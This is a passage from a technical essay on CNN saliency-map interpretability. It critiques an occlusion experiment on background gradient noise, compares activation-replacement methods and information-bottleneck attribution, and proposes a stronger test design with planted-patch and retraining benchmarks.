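$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i,$$

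where $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling block in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the step by which layer $i$ moves it.

In the CIFAR-10 network, the three-wide convolutions move one position at a time, and the two-wide pooling blocks normally move two. Each activation after the first convolution therefore depends on a region $1 + 2 = 3$ pixels wide, and the second convolution widens this to $3 + 2 = 5$. The first pooling layer adds 1, making 6. Neighboring positions are now two pixels apart, so the third convolution adds $2 \times 2$ to reach 10, and the fourth reaches 14. The last pooling layer brings the width to 16 pixels, half the width of the picture.

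The overlap between the two groups depends on the object's size and shape. For example, the object could be a 16-by-16-pixel square in the middle of the picture, in a network whose convolutions preserve the size of the feature map.

| Convolutional layer | Receptive field | Share of the picture | Background positions whose field includes object pixels | Object positions whose field includes background pixels |
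|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 0.9% | 9% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 × 5 | 2.4% | 19% | 44% |
| 3 | 10 × 10 | 9.8% | 42% | 75% |
| 4 | 14 × 14 | 19.1% | 69% | 94% |

In the fourth layer, only 4 of the 64 object positions depend on the object alone. If the margin survives occlusion of the background in that layer, the remaining activations may still contain a great deal of information about the grass. Occluding a position just outside the dog's outline can also remove evidence about the dog, which makes the background look more important than it is.

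These percentages exaggerate the problem, because the outer pixels of a receptive field usually have little influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that a central pixel can affect a unit through many paths and a pixel at the edge through very few. In the fourth layer of the CIFAR-10 network, counting along one row, each of the two central pixels has 23 paths to a unit and each of the outermost pixels has one. The middle 8 by 8 pixels make up a third of the receptive field's area but account for 75% of the paths. If all weights were equal and the pooling layer averaged its inputs, they would also account for 75% of the influence.

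Training can widen the area of the image that matters to a unit. When Luo and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10, the effective receptive field of its top convolutional units grew considerably but still didn't fill the image. That network had many more layers than the one in the occlusion experiment, so the amount of growth may be different there.

Leakage is a minor problem for occlusion in the first layer and a serious one in the fourth. An experimenter could exclude every position whose receptive field crosses the object's outline. In the example, this would leave 91% of the background positions and 77% of the object positions in the first layer, but almost no object positions in the fourth.

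Gradient can also reach a bright grass pixel through units centred on the dog, as the third section noted, and background occlusion leaves those units unchanged. The gradient at a pixel is a sum of contributions from all positions in a layer, so one can measure the share from these units without occluding anything. Setting the gradient to zero at the layer's object positions, then continuing backwards, gives the part of the map that came through the background positions. The rest came through the object positions. If most of the scatter came through the object positions, Kim and colleagues would have occluded the wrong activations.

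Even a perfect separation in the feature maps would not show how individual pixels affect the decision. Mueller points out that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. In an example he takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a grass pixel might raise two activations equally, one of which increases the margin while the other reduces it by the same amount. Occluding either activation would change the margin, but changing the pixel would not.

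### Which images and which activations

Kim and colleagues used only images that the network classified correctly. This makes the margin easy to interpret, but it leaves out about a quarter of the images, and these may be the ones in which the background mattered most. For example, the object might always contribute 3 to the margin, while the background adds 1 in three-quarters of the images and subtracts 4 in the rest. The margin in that last quarter would be −1, so the network would misclassify those images and the study would exclude them.

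| Share of images | Margin | Margin without the background | In the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4 | 3 | yes |
| 25% | −1 | 3 | no |

Every image in the sample keeps its label, so the background looks irrelevant, even though it causes all of the network's errors in the full dataset. Xiao and colleagues found that a mismatched background can make a network misclassify an object, which suggests that such cases are common enough to worry about. The remedy is to include misclassified images and measure whether occlusion changes the network's original answer, correct or not.

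The random order of occlusion was a more damaging choice. Kim and colleagues meant the February version to test the background activations that the gradient highlights, but they did not occlude those first. Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of a layer's activations and starts at 4. The layer has 100 background activations. The five with the largest gradients each add 1 to the margin, and the other 95 together subtract 5. If the background activations are occluded in random order, the margin stays at 4 on average throughout. Occluding the five highlighted activations first would lower it to −1, and the network would give the wrong answer.

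The end of the curve includes the highlighted activations too, so the final margin would have dropped if they mattered and the others did not. The random order therefore hides their effect only when other activations offset it. This can happen because a trained network adds up many positive and negative contributions, and the interference example from the second section depends on such offsetting. Ranking the activations by gradient and comparing the resulting curve with the random one would require no new masks and only a few more runs.

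Kim and colleagues also wrote in that version that the average margin stayed positive, "that is, the class does not change for most images". This doesn't follow, because a minority of images with large margins could keep the average positive even if the class changed for the rest.

When comparing object and background, it matters how much of the picture each one fills. Suppose removing the whole background causes a drop of 0.9 and removing the whole object causes a drop of 3. If the object takes up 64 of 256 positions, the drop per position is 0.047 for the object and 0.005 for the background, a ratio of ten. If the object takes up 192 positions, the drops per position are almost the same, at 0.016 and 0.014. The totals show which region the decision depends on more, while the drops per position are closer to what one needs for judging individual specks. Kim and colleagues don't give the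 areas, so a reader can't convert one into the other.

Finally, the experiment treats all background gradient as noise, whereas people usually use "noise" for the scattered look of the map. The two only partly overlap. The experiment's definition includes a smooth bright patch on the water next to a duck but leaves out speckle on the duck's wing.

This is the most serious gap after the one between sensitivity and reliance, because more careful occlusion would not close it. Even if the network relied on the background, the speckle might still be an accident of training, as in the example of the 1,000 water pixels. Showing that the network didn't rely on the background would also leave the speckle on the object unexplained. A test of the scatter itself would have to compare highlighted and unhighlighted activations within the same region, on both the object and the background.

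### What the comparison with the object can rescue

Kim and colleagues have a good reply to part of this criticism. The September version compares two kinds of occlusion in the same network on the same images, so a fault that affects both equally can't explain the difference between them. For example, occlusion may lower the margin simply because it gives the later layers unfamiliar input. If this accounts for 0.5 of the drop in both cases, measured drops of 3 and 0.9 correspond to real contributions of 2.5 and 0.4, and the gap is still 2.1.

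Leakage between the groups can even strengthen the reply. Suppose the object's evidence is worth 5 and the background's 1, and a fifth of each sits at the other group's positions. The object positions then hold $4 + 0.2 = 4.2$ and the background positions $1 + 0.8 = 1.8$. Occlusion would show a gap of 2.4 instead of the true gap of 4, understating how much more the object matters.

The faults don't always affect the object and background measurements equally. If the two kinds of evidence were each worth 3, but the object positions held 60% of the background's evidence and the background positions only 10% of the object's, the measured values would be $2.7 + 1.8 = 4.5$ for the object and $0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5$ for the background. The experiment would show a large difference where none existed. The table of receptive fields gives some reason to suspect an imbalance in this direction, at least for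 compact objects. Occluding areas of different sizes may also change how unfamiliar the resulting feature maps are to the network. Still, these faults would have to be large and unequal to reverse a clear difference, and the result agrees with Bersch and colleagues' finding that classifiers rely mainly on the object.

The absolute claim, however, is vulnerable to a shared fault, because it depends on how far the margin fell and how many images changed class, and such a fault distorts both numbers.

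## What to put in place of an occluded activation, and how to build a stronger test

Occluding an activation means replacing it with another value, and the later layers respond to the replacement as well as to the loss of the original. Kim and colleagues avoided covering pixels without retraining because they worried that an unfamiliar replacement could itself disrupt the network. The same concern applies to activations.

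### Zeros inside a feature map

A single zero does little harm in a ReLU network, but a solid block of zeros that ends exactly at the object's outline may create a border that the next layer responds to as it would to an edge in the picture.

Suppose a filter responds with 0.8 at four neighbouring positions, two on a dog and two on the grass to its right. A filter in the next layer computes each activation minus the one to its right, so it outputs 0 at the dog's outline. If an experimenter sets the two grass activations to zero, the second filter outputs $0.8 - 0 = 0.8$ there, a strong edge response that was absent before the occlusion.

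Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, saw this happen in a ResNet-50. When they filled a square in the middle of a dog photograph with zeros at every layer, the feature maps after the first residual block had a bright line along the top of the square. Their method, layer masking, also applies the mask at every layer, but first fills a strip inside the masked area with the average of the neighbouring unmasked values. In the example, the first grass position would get the value 0.8, and the false edge would disappear.

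Convolutions usually treat positions beyond the edge of the image as zeros. Kim and colleagues noticed that this occasionally produces high activations along the border. Rectified Gradient then highlighted the border instead of the object, so they blocked the gradient there. Zeroing the background would create the same kind of border around the object.

The shape of the mask can also reveal the class. Balasubramanian and Feizi hid objects behind masks that followed their outlines, then cut each mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to opposite corners. The pieces hide the same area but no longer have the object's shape. Switching from the broken mask to the object-shaped one should lower accuracy, because it hides the whole object. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy fell far less with black or grey masks than with layer masking, which suggests that the network was using the outline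 to identify the object. For a few classes, the mask instead biased the network away from the correct answer. For example, the network often classified a prairie grouse with its body blacked out as a "black grouse".

Kim and colleagues' masks also follow the object's outline, so occluding the object leaves an object-shaped hole, and occluding the background leaves a clean cut-out of the object. Either outline could help the network recognise the object, so the experiment may understate the importance of both regions.

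Retraining doesn't solve this problem, because it produces a different network from the one the saliency map describes. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, retrained a ResNet-50 on pictures with half of their patches blacked out, and the retrained network handled missing patches much better. To find out what the original network relied on, an experimenter needs a better replacement value.

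### Five replacement values

Let $A(x)$ stand for the occluded activations on image $x$. A small example shows what different replacements do to them. Suppose the background of every photograph is either grass or water, equally often. One filter responds to grass and another to water, so the background activations $(g, w)$ are $(2, 0)$ for grass and $(0, 2)$ for water. The margin is

$$m = 2\max(g, w) + 0.5g - 2,$$

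which is 3 with grass and 2 with water. In the table, $X$ and $X'$ are random photographs and $M(X, a)$ is the network's output when $a$ replaces the occluded activations. The noise $\varepsilon$ adds 1 to the active filter or subtracts 1 from it, with equal probability.

| Replacement | Formula | $(g, w)$ in the grass photograph | Its margin | Average squared change in margin, both photographs |
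|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | $0$ | (0, 0) | −2 | 20.5 |
| mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 4.25 |
| another image | $A(X')$ | (2, 0) or (0, 2) | 3 or 2 | 0.5 |
| fitted constant | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(M(X,a), M(X))]$ | (1.8, 0) | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| added noise | $A(x) + \varepsilon$ | (3, 0) or (1, 0) | 5.5 or 0.5 | 5.1 |

The network needs some background activation, but which kind hardly matters. Replacing the background activations with zeros makes it get both photographs wrong, which would suggest that its decision depends on the background, but replacing them with the fitted constant lowers the margin of the grass photograph by only 0.5. The mean does badly because no real photograph activates both filters halfway.

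*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways that replacing an activation can do damage. Deletion is the loss of the activation's information about the input. Spoofing is the damage done by what the replacement adds, either because it makes the input look like a different one or because it conflicts with the remaining activations. The first four replacements delete all the information, since none of them depends on the image being tested. Adding noise deletes only part of it, so in the example a later layer could still tell grass from water.

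Li and Janson's own method replaces the activation with a fitted constant, chosen to minimise a loss $L$ between the outputs of the altered and the original network. The example uses the squared change in margin as $L$. They prove that no other full deletion gives a smaller loss. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses for each value it might take, and an average can't be lower than the smallest of them. Any damage beyond that of the fitted constant must therefore come from spoofing.

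The right replacement depends on what one wants to know. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, splits a component's output into its average over a reference dataset and the deviation from that average. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the mean removes only the deviation. The deviation matters more in the dispute about noise, because a response that is the same in every photograph can't explain why the network classified one as a dog and another as a cat.

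The fitted constant is a good choice for this purpose, but it can hide evidence as well as reveal it. A constant fitted only on dog photographs could supply evidence for "dog", so one should fit it on separate images from all classes. If the first convolutional layer of the CIFAR-10 network preserves the image's size, it has $32 \times 32 \times 32 = 32{,}768$ activations, too many to fit a separate constant for each on a small sample. Using one constant for each of the 32 filters would reduce the risk of overfitting.

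### How much the choice changes the result

The best evidence on image classifiers comes from covering pixels. When Jain and colleagues blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". With a quarter of the picture hidden, its predictions were largely unrelated to what remained. Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour or with random colours gave similar results. The predictions of a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on enlarged CIFAR-10 images also changed quickly as patches were hidden.

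The ResNet-50's predictions flipped rapidly even when the researchers removed the least salient patches first. They also tested LIME, an attribution method that hides many random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting logits. Removing the regions LIME ranked highest changed the ResNet's predictions about as often as removing random regions. The black patches disrupted the predictions so much that they hid any difference between important and unimportant regions.

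Balasubramanian and Feizi got a clearer result by changing how they removed the patches. Their table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction removed, so a lower number means accuracy fell faster.

| Method | Random patches first | Most salient patches first |
|---|---|---|
| black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |

Replacing random parts of the picture with black or grey patches did more damage than replacing the most salient parts. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the crossword-like pattern that scattered patches make, whereas salient patches tend to lie together. With layer masking, removing the most salient parts did more damage, as expected.

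Kim and colleagues occluded activations in random order, so the background is full of scattered holes halfway along their curve and uniform again at the end. The pattern of holes could therefore affect the middle of the curve more than the end. It could also distort a comparison between highlighted and random activations if one group is more scattered than the other.

Even a small change in the replacement value can matter. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then replaced all but two of the 784 pixels. Accuracy was 99.5% when they filled the rest with the dataset's mean and 78.7% when they used the image's minimum. Filling with the maximum reversed the apparent importance of high- and low-ranked pixels. They suspect the effect depends mostly on whether the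 replacement preserves the digit's edges.

Researchers have compared replacements for internal activations mostly in language models. Li and Janson tested the attention heads and other blocks of the language model GPT-2 small on sentences where it has to supply the right name. For the median component, the loss with the fitted constant was 11.1% of that with zero, 33.0% of that with the mean and 17.7% of that with values from other inputs. By their definition, most of the damage from zeroing was spoofing.

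Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt before restoring individual activations. Adding Gaussian noise to the subject of a factual statement gave a clear peak in the middle layers of a larger GPT-2. Swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, gave a much weaker peak. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. Zhang and Nanda give tentative evidence that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms.

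The choice of replacement can also affect which components look important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searched GPT-2 small for heads that take over when others fail. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave a detection score of 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with the mean, where 0.5 is chance. But the choice made no clear difference in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). Disabling five heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with the mean, a difference well within the variation between samples.

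These figures may exaggerate the problem for Kim and colleagues' network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a language model's components, but ReLU units often output zero. Repeating the occlusion experiment with a second replacement value would show whether the problem affects their results.

### Controlling for the size of the change, and compensation

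Occluding an activation can do damage without deleting anything useful, either because the replacement is unfamiliar to the network or because that place in the network may be sensitive to any large change. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested for this sensitivity in image classifiers with a control that is easy to adapt.

One experiment replaced a block's output with its mean, which changes the output by some vector $\Delta$. The control shuffled the channels of $\Delta$ and added the result to the original output. The shuffled change has exactly the same size and enters at the same place, but no longer matches what the block computed. If both changes do equal damage, the damage is not evidence that the network needed what the block computed.

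In the smallest MambaVision, a classifier that combines two kinds of block, the real and shuffled changes lowered accuracy by almost the same amount on 50,000 ImageNet images. In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, the real change lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled one, so the control can detect an effect of content. Both changes had little effect on MambaVision's accuracy, which leaves less room for a difference between them.

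Kousar and Zia then found that removing all blocks of one type reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. The losses from shuffled changes to the same blocks compounded much less. When only one block was removed, the others had apparently made up for its loss, as backup components do in language models.

It is unclear how far this applies to the small CIFAR-10 network. MambaVision's mixer blocks add their output to a stream that runs past them, so information can bypass a missing block. The CIFAR-10 network is a plain chain of layers with no such bypass, though its filters may still duplicate one another. In a residual network, an experimenter should occlude the stream after the addition, because occluding only a block's output would leave the same background information in the stream.

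### Measuring how much information the network needs

Occlusion switches an activation off completely, in an order the experimenter chooses. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) instead uses an optimiser to find how much of each activation a trained network can lose. Its method, information bottleneck attribution, mixes noise into a feature map and measures how many bits of information each position still transmits.

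Let $R$ be the feature map at some layer. For each activation, the researchers estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over many images and draw noise $\epsilon$ from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The next layer then receives

$$Z = \lambda R + (1 - \lambda)\epsilon,$$

with a separate $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for every activation. At $\lambda = 1$ the activation passes unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0$ only noise gets through. Reducing the signal as the noise grows keeps the result close to the activation's usual range.

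The amount of information that $Z$ contains about $R$ is their mutual information, but computing it exactly would require the distribution of $Z$ over all images. Schulz and colleagues substitute a normal distribution $Q$ with the same means and standard deviations as $R$ and with independent activations. This gives

$$\mathcal{L}_I = \mathbb{E}_R\big[D_{KL}[P(Z|R)\,\|\,Q(Z)]\big] \ \ge\ I[R, Z],$$

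where $D_{KL}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The activations of a real feature map aren't independent, but the mistake can only make the estimate too high. A value of zero therefore really means that no information gets through.

For a single activation that lies $t$ standard deviations from its mean, the divergence works out at

$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[\frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 t^2 - 1}{2} - \ln(1 - \lambda)\right] \text{ bits}.$$

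With $t = 2$, this is about 4.9 bits at $\lambda = 0.9$, 1.2 bits at $\lambda = 0.5$, 0.04 bits at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0 bits at $\lambda = 0$. The heatmap's value at each position is the sum over the filters at that position.

The optimiser chooses the $\lambda$ values to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I.$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, which grows if the network loses confidence in the target class. The second charges for every bit transmitted, at a price $\beta$. In the version for single images, the search starts with every $\lambda$ at about 0.993, so the network works almost normally. It then takes ten steps, each averaged over ten copies of the image with different noise. The network's weights stay fixed. (A second version trains another network to predict the $\lambda$ values directly.)

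If the network still gives the right answer while a region transmits zero bits, it doesn't need that region. In one of Schulz and colleagues' examples, the faces of some monkeys transmit up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree transmits close to none, so the tree isn't necessary. Kim and colleagues wanted to draw this kind of conclusion about the background. The bottleneck also tests all positions together, so it doesn't depend on a random order.

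Schulz and colleagues also checked where the information lies, using 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which a box around the object covers less than a third of the picture. For a box of $n$ pixels, they counted how many of the $n$ highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. For a ResNet-50, the share was 62.0% for the bottleneck, 36.3% for saliency maps and 16.7% for random scores. The network can evidently classify many photographs using information mostly from the object, even though most of the saliency map's highest-scoring pixels fall outside the box.

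The guarantee is only that the network does not need a region with zero bits. Schulz and colleagues note that the network might still use such a region when no noise is present. For example, the optimiser can save bits by dropping one of the gazelle's two horns, although the network responds to both in the original image. They warn that the method may discard redundant evidence when a photograph shows several objects of the same class, and that heatmaps vary slightly from run to run.

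The classification term also makes it harder to explain the original decision, because it rewards the correct label whether or not the network predicted it. The optimiser therefore learns to suppress evidence against the correct class. The ResNet-50 normally classified 76.0% of the test images correctly, but it got 98.4% right with a bottleneck trained under a medium penalty on information, so the noise changed the answer for more than a fifth of the images. At ten times that penalty, accuracy fell to 42.7%, and a score of zero guarantees nothing for an image that the network then gets wrong. Using the network's original output as the target would better test what that output depended on.

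The noise matches each activation's mean and variance but not how neighbouring activations vary together, so later layers may still receive unfamiliar patterns. These would tend to make regions look more necessary than they are, because the optimiser would have to let some signal through to prevent the damage they cause.

Low resolution is the main limitation for the dispute about speckle. Schulz and colleagues placed the bottleneck in a ResNet-50 layer whose feature maps have 28 by 28 positions, each corresponding to a block of 8 by 8 pixels. They also smoothed $\lambda$ across positions to remove the grid that pooling and striding left in the heatmap. A map this coarse can show that the network doesn't need a patch of grass, and therefore doesn't need the specks on it. But if the patch does transmit information, the map can't show whether that information came from the bright specks or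 the dark pixels between them.

### A stronger occlusion experiment

A better test should compare the activations behind the specks with other activations in the same region, using replacements that disturb the network as little as possible. The occlusions in the following design require no retraining.

1. Take several thousand images with object masks, including images that the network misclassifies. ImageNet photographs with masks already exist; Balasubramanian and Feizi used a set called Pixel ImageNet. For each image, record the network's answer and the margin between that answer and the runner-up.
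2. At one layer, rank the active units by the absolute gradient of that margin. Do this separately for the background and the object, and call the top tenth of each group "highlighted".
3. For each highlighted set, draw at least ten random sets of the same size from the other active units in the same region. Draw ten more with activations of similar strength and a similar degree of scatter.
4. Occlude the highlighted set, each random set, the whole background, the whole object, and both together, in separate runs.
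5. Repeat every run with a constant fitted for each filter and with activations taken from the background of a randomly chosen photograph. Add zeros for comparison with the original experiment. Where a whole region is missing, pad its border as in layer masking.
6. Report the change in margin for every image and the share of images whose class changes, along with the averages.
7. Repeat at several layers, with networks trained from different random seeds, and with different architectures. One of them should use average pooling instead of max-pooling, and one should be trained against adversarial attacks, since such networks have cleaner maps.

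Step 3 needs both kinds of random set. The plain random sets test whether bright places in a saliency map matter more than others, which is what a reader of the map wants to know. If the highlighted activations are weaker than the rest, occluding them will do less damage because it changes less. The sets matched for strength would show whether this explains the result. Kousar and Zia's shuffled changes are less suitable here because adding them to ReLU activations can produce negative values, which never occur in the network.

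Selecting units by absolute gradient mixes those that raise the margin with those that lower it, so their effects can offset each other. The comparison is therefore worth repeating for each sign separately. A drop after removing only units with positive gradients calls for some caution, because the gradient already predicts it for small changes. Researchers should check whether the class changes and whether the effect is as large as the gradient predicts.

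Experimenters also need to decide beforehand how small a difference they will treat as no difference. As Kousar and Zia point out, failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two effects are equal. They chose a limit of 0.10 percentage points before their main runs and required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within it.

A limit of one percentage point would be reasonable for the share of changed classes. Suppose that occluding the highlighted set and occluding a random set give different outcomes for 4% of images, half in each direction. With $n$ images, the 90% interval for the difference is about $\pm 1.645\sqrt{0.04/n}$. For 100 images, as in the original experiment, the interval is ±3.3 points, which is far too wide for a one-point limit. For 2,000 images, it is ±0.7 points.

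The researchers should write down what each result would mean before running the experiment.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Highlighted background units change the class more often than both kinds of random set, with both main replacements | The noise is informative about what the network relies on |
| Highlighted and random background units differ by less than the limit, and occluding the whole background changes few classes | The noise is a poor guide to what the network relies on |
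| Highlighted and random background units differ by less than the limit, but occluding the whole background changes many classes | The network uses the background, but the specks don't show where |
| Occluding the background has little effect, but occluding both regions does much more damage than occluding the object | The background is backup evidence |
| The two main replacements give opposite results | No conclusion, because the replacement decides the outcome |

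Making the same comparison between highlighted and random units on the object would test the speckle there, which background occlusion leaves untested. If highlighted units mattered more than random ones on the object but not on the background, the map would be reliable only on the object, where people already trust it.

Repeating the test on networks trained from several seeds may show that the specks move from one network to the next, as Woerl and colleagues' results suggest, while each network depends on its own specks. That result would support the view that the specks are informative, but only for explaining a particular network's decision.

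Computing time is not a major obstacle. Kousar and Zia ran seven versions of an intervention on 50,000 images in 14 minutes on one older graphics card. The runs on the small CIFAR-10 network would be even faster, although someone would have to draw the masks.

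## Tests with image regions known to be uninformative

Occlusion measures what a network relies on, but it doesn't show whether the highlighted pixels carry information about the label. This is hard to establish in a natural photograph, because even background grass may well help to predict a gazelle. Experimenters can avoid the problem by adding a region that can't help to predict the label. If a saliency map still highlights that region, brightness in the map isn't a reliable sign that pixels carry information about the label.

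The region has to be independent of the rest of the image as well as of the label. A region independent only of the label could still help predict the label in combination with other pixels, like the pixel in the second section that recorded only the lighting.

### A patch in the corner

In their training dataset occlusion experiment, Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a random ten-by-ten-pixel patch and trained their small network from scratch. Its test accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 74.6% for the network trained on intact images, so they expected it to have learned to ignore the patch. But the gradient inside the patch was not zero.

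They asked readers to look only at an eight-by-eight area of the patch. The first layer's filters are three pixels wide, so a filter centred on the edge of the patch also covers pixels from the rest of the image. Every first-layer unit that covers a pixel in the smaller area takes its input only from the patch.

The experiment shows that a gradient can be nonzero where there is no label information. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that all noise is irrelevant. Because a nonzero gradient may be very small, the patch's brightness in the saliency map is more informative than whether its gradient is nonzero.

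To compare attribution methods, Kim and colleagues summed the absolute attribution values inside the patch for each test image and drew box plots of the totals. A variant of Rectified Gradient, which spreads the gradient over each pooling block in proportion to the activations, had the lowest totals. The basic version and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, also had low totals. The other methods, including the plain saliency map, assigned what the researchers call non-trivial attribution to the patch.

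A blank map would get a perfect score on this measure. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by thresholding the other methods' maps to make them about as sparse as those from their own method. Dividing the patch's total by the whole map's total would have addressed it more directly.

### What a network learns about a constant pixel

The experiment supports different conclusions about the network depending on whether the "random patch" was generated once for all images or separately for each one. In the February text and in the quantitative section of the September version, Kim and colleagues state that all images shared one patch, but the September version's main description of the experiment does not specify which.

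If the patch is shared, each of its pixels has the same value $c$ in every image. Let $v$ be the weight from such a pixel to some unit, $b$ the constant that the unit adds (its bias), and $\delta$ the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's pre-activation. Plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ makes the changes

$$\Delta b = -\eta\,\delta, \qquad \Delta v = -\eta\,\delta\, c = c\,\Delta b.$$

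This holds at every step, so training that starts from $v_0$ and $b_0$ ends at

$$v = v_0 + c\,(b - b_0).$$

If $c$ isn't zero, the weight changes whenever the bias does. It reaches zero only by coincidence, because the loss depends only on the sum $vc + b$, and many combinations of $v$ and $b$ give the same sum.

Suppose $c = 0.5$, $v$ starts at 0.1, $b$ starts at 0, and the unit works best when $vc + b = 1$. Training raises $b$ to 0.76 and $v$ to 0.48. The pixel can then be bright in the saliency map although it is identical in all images. Setting it to zero would lower the pre-activation by 0.24, so the network relies on it a little, as it relies on a bias.

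Kim and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. This division largely cancels the effect of $c$'s size, so the weight moves about as far as the bias, in the same direction if $c$ is positive and the opposite direction if negative.

The derivation applies to the later layer of 256 units, but not directly to the first layer, where a convolutional filter uses the same weights across the whole image. If the convolutions preserve the size of their input, the top left position of the last pooled feature map depends on exactly the ten-by-ten patch and the padding beyond the image's border. Its 64 activations are then the same for every image, so the weights from them to the 256 units act as extra biases. The activations change as the filters change during training, but at any one step they are constant across images.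 We should therefore expect some gradient inside a shared patch even when a network has learned its task well.

A patch redrawn for each image is different, because responding to it does harm. Suppose a unit's output is $s + v\xi$, where $s$ comes from the rest of the picture and $\xi$ is a patch pixel with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the target is $t$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s + v\xi - t)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(s-t)^2\big] + v^2\sigma^2.$$

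The last term shrinks $v$ towards zero, multiplying it by $1 - 2\eta\sigma^2$ at each step on average. Pixel values spread evenly between −1 and 1 have a variance $\sigma^2$ of 1/3. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.01, $v$ would fall to about 0.1% of its starting value after 1,000 steps.

Shared filters can prevent this. Suppose one weight $u$ multiplies both the patch pixel $\xi$ and a useful pixel $s$ of variance 1, and the network should output $s$. The expected squared error of $u(s + \xi)$ is $(u-1)^2 + u^2/3$, which is smallest at $u = 0.75$. The gradient is then 0.75 at both pixels, because lowering the weight to suppress the patch also weakens the signal. Later layers with separate weights for each position can remove part of the patch's effect. But of the 64 positions in the last pooled feature map of Kim and colleagues' network, 15 depend on both the patch and the picture around it,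 so some gradient would probably remain at the patch.

A patch redrawn for each image would be better evidence that the noise is spurious, because the network would be sensitive to pixels that can only mislead it. With either kind of patch, Kim and colleagues could have tested whether the network relied on it by putting a different patch in the test images and counting how many predictions changed.

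### Ranking pixels and retraining

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) began with ordinary images rather than ones with an artificial planted patch. They tested whether pixels that are bright in a saliency map carry more label information than dark ones. To do this, they extended remove-and-retrain, Sara Hooker and colleagues' method of deleting highly ranked pixels from a dataset and training a new network on what is left.

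Their measure, DiffROAR, starts from a trained network and ranks each image's pixels by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit. One new dataset keeps the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each image and sets the others to zero, and a second keeps the bottom $k$ per cent. The researchers train a new network of the same architecture on each dataset and subtract the test accuracies:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k).$$

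A positive score means the bright pixels are more useful for predicting the label. A random ranking scores zero on average. Shah and colleagues averaged over five runs, for values of $k$ from 5% upwards.

| Dataset | Network | Score with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | fully connected | positive for all $k$ below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | fully connected | for most $k$, no better than a random ranking |
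| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | negative for $k$ below 40% |
| ImageNet-10 (ImageNet in ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | negative for $k$ below 40% |

So for the two ResNets, a new network learned more from the darkest pixels than from the brightest. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had positive scores on all four datasets, and stronger attacks during training raised the scores. Three other convolutional architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at $k = 20\%$ after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial training.

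Shah and colleagues got the same results when they replaced the deleted pixels with noise instead of zeros, and when they varied the retraining settings. The results were less consistent without retraining. The ResNets showed a similar pattern, but the fully connected networks had positive scores after both kinds of training.

These findings are strong evidence against reading a saliency map as a map of label information. They are weaker evidence about which pixels the original network relies on, because that network supplies only the ranking. Suppose two pixels each reveal the class and the original network uses only the first. The second is just as useful to a new network, so a map that correctly highlighted only the first would gain nothing in DiffROAR. Shah and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is its assumption that retrained networks learn the same features as the original.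 They add that the method can't work on a dataset in which every pixel is equally informative.

The pattern of deleted pixels may also affect the scores. It depends on the gradient for the predicted class, so the new network can infer the class from it even if the surviving pixel values are useless. This can happen with both datasets. A negative score could arise partly because the bottom pixels' pattern carries more information about the class. Filling the deleted pixels with noise instead of zeros makes the pattern harder to detect but doesn't remove it.

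### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

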